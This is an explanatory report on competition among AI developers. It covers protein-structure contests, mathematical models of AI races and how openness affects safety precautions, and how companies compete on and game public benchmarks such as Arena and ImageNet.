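Drug companies hold many protein structures they have never put in the Protein Data Bank. For the 2024 round of CASP, Roche provided 208 structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, and Idorsia provided 20. It was the first time CASP had obtained such data from drug companies. CASP tested entrants on these structures, so a company could find out which method worked best on its kind of problem without giving rivals an advantage in training.

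Training on private structures is more sensitive, because they can reveal which drugs a company is working on. In 2025, a consortium of competing drug companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, set out to train a version of the open model OpenFold3 on its members' structures without any member seeing another's. The method, federated learning, sends the model to each company's computers and then combines what it has learned there. Academics were not to have access to the resulting model.

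In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported results for IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it keeps for itself and its partners. BioAtlas' *High-fidelity antibody and biologic interfaces* (2026) describes strong results on difficult antibody problems, but notes that how widely they hold will depend on which test cases were used and on whether others can reproduce them. CASP could answer those questions if Isomorphic entered. The organisers tested AlphaFold 3 themselves through its public server, but they can't do the same with IsoDDE, which doesn't have one.

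### How protein folding differs from general-purpose AI

CASP let outsiders confirm DeepMind's lead and measure how quickly they were catching up. They could catch up so quickly partly because of conditions that hardly exist for general-purpose AI. The most important is the Protein Data Bank, which let university groups that understood AlphaFold 2 train on the same structures as DeepMind. A group that understood a leading language model would still lack its developer's data. Copying AlphaFold was also fairly cheap. OpenFold needed millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which donors and drug companies could provide, while the leading AI developers spend billions.

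Protein folding also has clear right answers, because judges can compare each prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory. Each round of CASP uses new structures, so entrants can't have trained on them. General-purpose models do many tasks for which no experiment can establish the right answer.

DeepMind could also stop competing once it had solved the problem. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Scientific American that the company had picked a problem on which it could clearly show whether it had succeeded. A clear test can therefore attract a powerful competitor and give it a reason to leave once it has won. A company that sells a general-purpose model has no comparable stopping point. CASP offers little evidence on safety, since entrants gained no time by skipping safety tests.

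In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members had moved to Isomorphic Labs and others to work on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, Kohli said DeepMind's strategy had shifted from single scientific problems towards systems based on Gemini, in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. The AlphaFold database and server stayed online. Moult doubted the breakup would do much harm, because so many other groups were already continuing the work.

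## What do formal models of AI races say about openness?

Entrants in CASP couldn't get ahead by skipping safety tests, so the protein contest can't show how a public ranking affects rivals who can get ahead that way. Researchers have studied that problem mostly with mathematical models, in which they give each competitor a few choices and a payoff and work out what sensible competitors would do. This method shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but not how AI companies really behave. The assumptions matter here because the main models lead to different conclusions about whether rivals should know more about each other.

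*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, which represents its skill and resources. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

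A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

### How the leader chooses its safety level

Suppose that all capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, and would then build a working AI with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

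*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, unless its lead Δ is larger than *e*, in which case it can be completely safe.

Suppose Amber and Cobalt enter this race with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1. If Amber takes every precaution, it scores 0.5. Cobalt can then lower its safety level to 0.69, score 0.51 and win, with a 69% chance of a working AI. To prevent this, Amber has to cut its own safety level to 0.3. Cobalt could then tie only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has nothing to gain. Amber wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity were 0.5, Amber could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%.

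### The effect of knowing more

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows any capability, including its own. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
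| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The middle column shows the pattern the model is known for, in which danger increases as teams know more. The right-hand column shows an exception, in which public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and teams differ little in capability.

The bottom two rows are the ones to compare when asking about a leaderboard. A company tests its own models whether or not there is a public ranking, so it already has a fair idea of its own capability. (In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were closer to the top row, because nobody knew how hard the problem was.)

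In the model, making capabilities public raises the danger when the teams are close and lowers it when one is far ahead. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. Suppose Amber is at 1.9 and Cobalt at 1.8. If Amber knows only its own capability, it believes it is probably well ahead, chooses a safety level of 0.95 and wins with a 5% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, Amber learns it leads by only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Now suppose Amber is at 1.2 and Cobalt at 0.1. If Amber knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, Amber sees that Cobalt can't catch up and takes every precaution.

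Public knowledge of teams' capabilities makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. The added danger usually outweighs the added safety if enmity between the teams is high. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if all the teams happen to be weak, which is unlikely, whereas when they are public, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

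### Luck and the size of the gap

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption. They describe two countries developing a dangerous military technology, and make the chance of winning depend on the performance gap and on a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. If country 1 has performance *k*₁ and country 2 has *k*₂, then

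chance that country 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

If country 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 10 and 99% when *m* is 50. Armstrong's model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, so luck still matters a fair amount. Extra luck increases caution most among close rivals. If both can see that they are nearly level and that a small advantage does little to decide the winner, they gain little from cutting corners and quickly restore their precautions. Countries that know only their own capability restore precautions more slowly as luck increases, because their rival is, on average, further from them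 in capability.

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in early research, when nobody knows what will work, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Most commercial AI models are new versions of earlier ones, which suggests high decisiveness. But the lead changes often, so being slightly ahead can't do much to determine who wins.

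The paper's historical examples come mainly from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. The US hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Honest figures might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, instead sped up the US by showing that it was close behind. A US programme that had been drifting put up a satellite within four months. These cases show that news about a rival can speed up or slow down a government. They are weaker evidence about safety, since they mostly concern how fast and how much each side built.

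Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Both sides then take less care, because each bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version is probably closer to commercial AI, where the company in second place releases its model too.

A wide gap can also be dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a rival that is behind and only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, however, a wider gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. A leaderboard that shows one side far behind might therefore alarm that side, even if it reassures the leader.

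### Watching a rival slow down

In Armstrong's model and in Emery-Xu's, each competitor makes one choice and cannot revise it. Real companies can watch each other and respond. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same, and Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, and in both of their 2026 papers they examine when companies could slow down together without a government to enforce it.

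*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that choose their speed of development at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies can race at top speed, or they can pace themselves by moving only as fast as safety knowledge does. Each is tempted to race because it would earn more by being in front, but it may hold back because it expects its rival to notice and race too.

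How much the companies can see of each other's work matters only at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is low, they race even when they can see everything. If the risk is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace however long it takes each to see what the other is doing. In between, whether they can keep to the safe pace depends on how long cheating can go unnoticed.

Suppose that a company's internal models become visible only after a delay. The company can race during the delay while its rival paces, and it keeps the lead it has built even after the rival starts racing. The paper gives a formula for the value of this cheating. With the growth and discount rates from one of its examples and a constant risk of disaster, pacing is worth 0.400 to each company. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 if it notices after 0.3 units of time, and 0.410 if it notices after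 a whole unit. Cheating is worth more than pacing once the delay exceeds about 0.61 units, so secrecy can destroy an arrangement that both companies prefer. The unit of time is arbitrary, so these numbers can't be used to work out how many months would be too long for AI companies.

Even a short delay doesn't guarantee restraint. Openness makes a mutual slowdown possible, but if each company expects the other to race, racing remains a sensible response, however much they can see.

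A leaderboard of released models doesn't show internal capability, which is the information that matters here. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore suggests that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by letting staff from a group such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) track development from inside the company.

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies for which stopping development is permanent. Development itself creates the risk of disaster, so the risk ends once both stop. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is too slow, both may continue until disaster is certain. But faster detection can do harm when a company is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. With moderate trust, faster detection means a company loses little by waiting for the other to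 stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still, because the rival will then follow almost immediately.

Perfect visibility also doesn't remove the reward for being ahead. In one of the paper's examples, companies stop when their technology reaches about 1.0 if market shares don't depend on who is more advanced. If market shares do depend on it, companies may go on to about 3.5, even though they see just as much as in the first case.

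### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn one another's capability, which no team can change, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company instead learns how fast its rival is moving and can respond to the rival's restraint with its own. *Racing to Ruin* points out that this response is impossible in a model where everyone chooses only once. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible.

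The models also differ in whether rivals can punish a team later. Armstrong's race ends when one team wins, and nobody can punish the winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, profits continue as long as there is no disaster, so the threat of a future race can deter companies. A company that expected to win outright within a few months would have little reason to fear what its rivals might do afterwards.

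A public leaderboard provides both kinds of information. One month's scores show how close the rivals are, and a year of scores shows how fast each is moving. The effect of public measurement depends heavily on whether the companies already have an understanding about restraint. If they don't, a rival's good score only gives them a reason to hurry, but if they do, they can use the same score to check whether the rival is keeping to it.

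Public knowledge can help even in Armstrong's one-shot race if the companies can sign an agreement beforehand. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The winner then keeps less, and the losers see some of the money go to causes they approve of, so every company has less reason to cut corners. Suppose Amber and Cobalt, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, each promise to give away half. If they consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.625. Amber can then choose a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3, which lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 52%.

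Bova and colleagues found that companies would often accept a wider range of promises to pay out if they won the race once they knew one another's capabilities. But these promises work only if the companies trust the winner to pay, and courts might struggle to enforce them against a company that had just won the world's most powerful technology.

### What a month of delay is worth

Armstrong's safety level and Fudenberg and Koh's speeds are abstract quantities, but the economist Li Gan uses months and percentages to model a similar problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper considers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and a larger share shortens the period. A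 fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

When the period ends, one company wins a commercial prize. Each month that a company arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ measures how sensitive the contest is to arrival dates. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A company that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that arrive at the same time has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

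The companies also share a hazard. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. Slower development gives safety research more time, so in Gan's baseline a month of delay reduces the danger. Call the reduction *V* if every company delays by a month. (Gan measures it in cumulative hazard, a running total of risk. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.)

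Now suppose there are three level companies, and one considers delaying by a month on its own. The calculation has three parts:

1. The company loses some of its chance of the prize. A month costs it about 1.7 percentage points out of its 33%. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of what the companies can gain (π = 0.5), so the loss is worth 2.5% of the company's stake.
2. It also has to wait a month longer for its money. At a discount rate of *r* = 0.25% a month, the total cost rises to 2.75%.
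3. The danger falls by only a third of *V*, because the other two companies carry on as before.

The company therefore delays only if *V*/3 is more than 2.75%, which means that *V* must be more than about 8.3%. For *N* companies, the hurdle that *V* must clear is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

If a common rule makes all three companies delay together, their odds don't change and the danger falls by the full *V*. The only downside is the wait, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by more than 0.25%. A month's delay that reduced the hazard by 3% would benefit the three companies together, but none of them would choose it alone.

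In Gan's baseline, racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research, finish the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that suits them best, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. If only one company adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

Gan calls this calibration illustrative, and its figures are not estimates for any real company. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. This choice largely determines the size of the contest's part of the hurdle. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times.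 In surveys, AI researchers' typical estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, but below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed research share. The finding that the two hurdles differ is more dependable than the size of the gap, because they differ whenever a company gains from being early and rivals share the danger.

The hurdle also rises with the number of companies, from 5.0% for two to 10.6% for four when the prize is the same. Free datasets and scoring help new groups enter, so shared benchmarks might intensify a race by adding competitors, though few newcomers could become leading developers.

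Gan also calculates what would happen if every company had to spend more on safety:

| Computing power for safety | Capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research makes any given speed less dangerous, and the companies use part of that improvement to go faster. In the bottom row they leave no computing power for customers, because Gan's companies earn nothing from customers until the period ends. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much real companies would speed up. Still, the table suggests that requirements for safety work, such as the audits in the White House accord of September 2026, could reduce the danger without slowing anyone down.

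### Sharing scores or sharing methods

Gan doesn't model a leaderboard, but publishing scores alone wouldn't change the hurdle. Suppose the three companies publish their scores every month and keep their methods to themselves. Each still does its own research and arrives on its own date, so a month's lead still improves its odds. A company that slows down alone still removes only a third of the danger. Those two factors determine the hurdle, so it stays at 8.3%.

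If customers choose suppliers by rank, publishing scores might make a small lead more valuable, which means a higher κ. When Gan doubles κ, companies use 95% of their computing power for research, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. When Gan halves κ, they use 8% and the chance falls to 49%. However, companies in this model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't use scores to check on one another and slow down together, which is the benefit that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes.

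A public ranking can also give teams a smaller prize to win before anyone reaches general AI. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) modeled a contest where teams invest in research and may earn an intermediate prize, a valuable result short of general AI. They found that the possibility of such a prize makes it more likely that someone reaches the final goal. This suggests that prizes for progress can intensify a race, even if they leave losing teams less desperate. Bova and colleagues note that the model doesn't cover safety, so it can't be used to judge how these prizes affect precautions.

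Sharing methods changes the incentives much more. If every company immediately publishes all its findings about capability, they all work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so none can improve its odds by hurrying. If one company slows its research by the equivalent of a month, the common frontier moves back by about a third of a month. The danger falls by a third of *V*, and the loss from waiting is a third of 0.25%. Since both are reduced to a third, each company faces the same hurdle as under a common rule.

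Gan describes this as an ideal and gives three reasons why real publication falls short of it:

- **Delay.** A company that publishes its findings late keeps a head start in the meantime. With κ at 0.075, a company six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44% chance of the prize instead of 33%.
- **Private research.** A company that shares some findings and keeps others can still get ahead with what it keeps.
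- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach companies in other countries, which the model leaves out. Publishing only within one country would require some way of keeping foreigners out.

Gan's model also assumes that the common frontier moves at a speed set by the average of the companies' research, so three companies that pool their findings go no faster than one working alone. In practice, sharing usually saves people from repeating one another's work. Programmers in the genomics contest did less work when code was open, but the best of them still produced a far better program. If AI companies published everything and didn't cut back their research, they would probably progress faster than they do now.

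Bostrom returned to the subject alone in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and took a less favourable view of shared methods. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short run. In the long run, openness about safety techniques and goals looked beneficial to him, but openness about source code, scientific findings and perhaps capabilities could bring rivals closer together just as very advanced AI arrives. A company with a narrow lead would risk losing it by taking precautions that slow it down.

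Armstrong's formula also implies that openness can increase danger. If shared methods cut Amber's lead from 0.3 to 0.1, then with an enmity of 1, its safety level falls from 0.3 to 0.1. In Gan's ideal case, the lead disappears completely and the danger falls. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can always get ahead by dropping a precaution, whereas Gan's companies have fixed safety spending and anything they discover reaches their rivals immediately. Partial openness may therefore be the worst arrangement, since it brings companies closer together while leaving each of them a way to get ahead.

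### Whether rivals would choose to share

Gan's calculation assumes that companies already publish everything, but a company in a race has little reason to start doing so. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage research race in which companies can keep a first success secret. When they are unsure how hard the problem is, knowledge passes to the rival only if one of them completes the first stage soon after the start. The paper also reviews research that gives other reasons to disclose, such as discouraging a rival or preventing it from patenting the same idea, but none of these would lead a company to publish everything at once.

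A leader might share more if it got something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side gains from keeping it. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. Both sides need a measure they trust to know whether the gap is in that range, and a shared benchmark could provide one.

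## How do leading AI developers compete on public benchmarks?

Companies and governments use public benchmarks to judge how far apart rivals are. But AI developers also advertise with their scores, so they have a reason to publish early and to make the scores look as good as possible.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tested a model on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. Both models solved five problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, which only 67 of the 630 students won. Only Google had officially entered, but OpenAI published its result first (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

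The Olympiad's judges had agreed to mark some AI companies' answers, including Google's, and had asked those companies to wait until 28 July before publishing. OpenAI, which was not part of this arrangement, had three former medallists mark its answers and announced its result on Saturday 19 July. OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that a member of the Olympiad's board had given it permission to publish after that day's closing ceremony. On Monday the organisers let the other companies publish too, and Google announced its result that day, a week before the original date. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that OpenAI's post prompted Google to announce early.

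A company that changes its plans because a rival has gone first is clearly racing, but these companies were racing for publicity. Neither was about to put its model on general sale. OpenAI expected to hold its model back for many months, and Google planned to start with a small group of testers. The episode is good evidence that both companies cared about who claimed the milestone, but it isn't evidence that either took less care about safety.

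It also isn't clear how similar the two results were. Google gave its model extra training on mathematical problems and put general hints about Olympiad questions in its instructions, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). A researcher at OpenAI called the company's computing costs "very expensive" but wouldn't give a figure. The judges confirmed that Google's answers were correct but didn't examine the model that produced them. The organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped, according to an AFP report in the Himalaya Times (2025).

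### What a high rank is worth

The best-known ranking of language models is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as a credible guide to quality. Customers tend to use highly ranked models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) matched Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic.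 This doesn't prove that customers follow the ranking, since they may have tried the models and reached the same view as the voters. OpenRouter also accounts for only part of the world's AI use.

Developers usually end up with several versions of a new model, each slightly better at different tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a clear lead in an arena can settle which version they release. The paper also describes how quickly rivals respond to one another. Google's Gemini took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT took it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini took it back the next day. Nobody develops a new model in a week, so Singh and colleagues think Google was already testing several versions. A company that has other versions ready can respond to a rival almost at once, as BellKor did in the Netflix Prize with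 work it had held back.

### How developers divide their effort

Developers of language models have to decide which skills to improve, such as coding, mathematics or creative writing. Raman and colleagues model this decision as a contest in which each developer spreads its investment over several skills and voters compare the resulting models on each skill. A developer's payoff is its average share of the votes against its rivals, with some skills counting for more than others, minus the cost of its investment.

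Suppose Amber and Cobalt now make language models, and voters care equally about coding and writing. The same investment improves Amber's coding four times as much as its writing, and Cobalt's writing four times as much as its coding. Each further improvement in a skill costs more than the last. With the costs in one of the paper's examples, if Cobalt works only on writing, Amber can do no better than to work only on coding. If Amber also put a little money into writing, the extra votes would be worth only half of what they cost.

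Amber then wins two-thirds of the votes on coding and one-third of the votes on writing, or half of the votes overall. It would also have won half if neither company had invested anything. The contest gives users better models, but neither company has gained on the other.

A shared ranking therefore doesn't have to make all models alike. Developers with the same strengths may well settle on the same mix of skills, but those with different strengths can specialise. Even developers with different strengths can converge if one skill counts for much more than the rest. In another of the paper's examples, a single skill carries 65% of the weight, and both developers concentrate on it despite working in very different ways. Whoever chooses the weights can therefore influence what the whole field works on.

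Raman and colleagues looked at Arena's records from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organisations. A developer's new model usually improved most on the skills where the developer had been furthest behind the best rival. A deficit 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers that had released enough models to study.

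Some of this catching up could be due to luck. If a model is unlucky with its votes, it looks worse than it is, and its successor seems to have improved more than it did. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that luck alone probably didn't explain the pattern. They also found that developers caught up mainly where they were weak, rather than where a rival was unusually strong. A company would want to fix its weak spots even if it had no rivals, so the catching up is only modest evidence of racing.

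Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose by a factor of 2.4, so the leading companies didn't narrow these gaps just by releasing more models.

The models still had different strengths. Google's and Meta's tended to be relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's showed a different pattern. Customers also spread their use across more companies. But the differences between developers grew at first and then shrank, so it's too early to say whether specialisation will last.

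Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Developers can also catch up by hiring a rival's staff, reading published research or buying more computing power. Voters may find it harder to choose between two good answers than between a good one and a bad one, which would shrink the score gaps even if the models were no closer on difficult work. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of the ranking because there are no similar developers who couldn't see it to use as a comparison.

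In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead in the race to build a very powerful AI is smaller. The narrower gaps on Arena are at best a rough guide to that lead, because Arena measures whose answers people prefer.

### How competition distorts the scores

By March 2026, the top model on Arena was winning only 58% of the votes against the model in 20th place, according to Hays and colleagues. That is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place. With scores this close, a little luck can move a model up several places, and a company can improve its chances of a lucky score by taking the test many times.

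A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had done this years earlier on the ImageNet photographs. Teams could check their programs against the hidden test data only through the organisers' server, and only twice a week. ImageNet (2015) found that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, about four times as many as the rules allowed. The team could therefore keep whatever happened to suit the test data, as Cobalt did in the mushroom contest.

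The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. With gaps this small, even a slight unfair advantage could have changed the order. ImageNet's organisers asked the Baidu team not to take part for 12 months. The team apologised and called the extra submissions a mistake. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

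Arena's rules allowed companies to test many unreleased versions of a model anonymously and later publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. They found no private versions from universities.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a company might gain by entering several copies or versions of a model and keeping the best score. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. But with margins of that size, the highest score among 27 identical copies would typically be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of another model, which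 scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that every developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, and that the bonus would fade as new users voted. Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect, but their estimate came from a simulation that depended on how much they assumed the versions varied. Their paper is also inconsistent, giving about 100 extra points for 10 versions in a summary but about 50 for 20 in the main text. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

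LMArena has the better argument about luck, because new votes gradually correct a lucky score. But they don't remove the advantage of trying dozens of versions and keeping the one that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, but the model that Arena's voters prefer may not be the best for other people.

Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters, which was different from the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). It also added the downloadable version to the site. Willison was disappointed by LMArena's response to Singh and colleagues because it didn't address the incentive to enter many models and hide the weaker results. The hidden scores would also have helped outsiders judge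 how well each company was doing.

Private testing gives a company data as well as scores, because the company can see what users ask its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on Arena, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received about 30%. When the researchers trained a model with a larger share of Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human voters.

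Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena later adopted a milder policy. It still tested unreleased models but marked their scores as preliminary until enough people had voted after the release. This helps correct for luck, but outsiders still can't see how many versions a company tried.

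A company could gain an advantage even if Arena published every score. Hays and colleagues compare an extra copy of a model to a lottery ticket, because each copy collects its own votes and the company needs only one of them to finish first. They propose that each company should also have to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose Amber enters two identical copies of a model and ranks copy A above copy B:

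| Copy A's score from votes | Copy B's score from votes | Amber's best score now | Amber's best score under the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,210 | 1,190 | 1,210 | 1,210 |
| 1,190 | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,190 |

Under the proposal, Amber's best score is always the one that copy A earned, so copy B is nearly useless. Adding it slightly changes every other model's score, but this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. If companies rank their models honestly, the overall ranking also becomes more accurate, because a company knows things about its models that a limited number of votes can't reveal. However, companies could still test versions in private and enter only the best one.

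### Tests that nobody has seen

Sculley and colleagues argue that AI developers should rely less on fixed benchmarks and more on competitions in which all entrants face a new test at the same time, because it is hard to prepare for questions that don't exist yet. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had found out. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published results. In the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether programs can repair software, the organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on faults people had reported in the meantime.

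Sculley and colleagues accept the drawback that nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the questions are no longer new once the entrants have seen them. They also consider the objection that a deadline keeps out good ideas that arrive late. In their experience, combining the entries after a contest seldom improves much on the best ones, which suggests that the entrants had already found most of what could be found under the rules. Sculley and colleagues worked at Kaggle, which Google owns, so they have an interest in promoting competitions, but their argument about leaked questions is still a good one.

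Competitions that require entrants to hand over their models, such as ARC Prize, don't easily suit the leading developers. The Mathematical Olympiad offers a compromise, because its problems are new each year and the companies can keep their models. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that in 2026 the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to answer by a fixed deadline without human help. But as long as the companies run their own models, the organisers largely have to trust them to follow the rules.

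### Are the benchmarks still shared?

Most of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one company's announcements, and Baack and colleagues report that 38.5% appeared in just one release. Only a few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME 2025, from an American mathematics contest. Developers also disagreed about which abilities a given benchmark measured. Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement.

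A less cynical explanation for some of this variety is that companies sell different products and, in Raman and colleagues' model, sometimes specialise in different skills. But readers could struggle to distinguish a company that chose its tests honestly from one that searched for a flattering result, because the two could publish very similar announcements.

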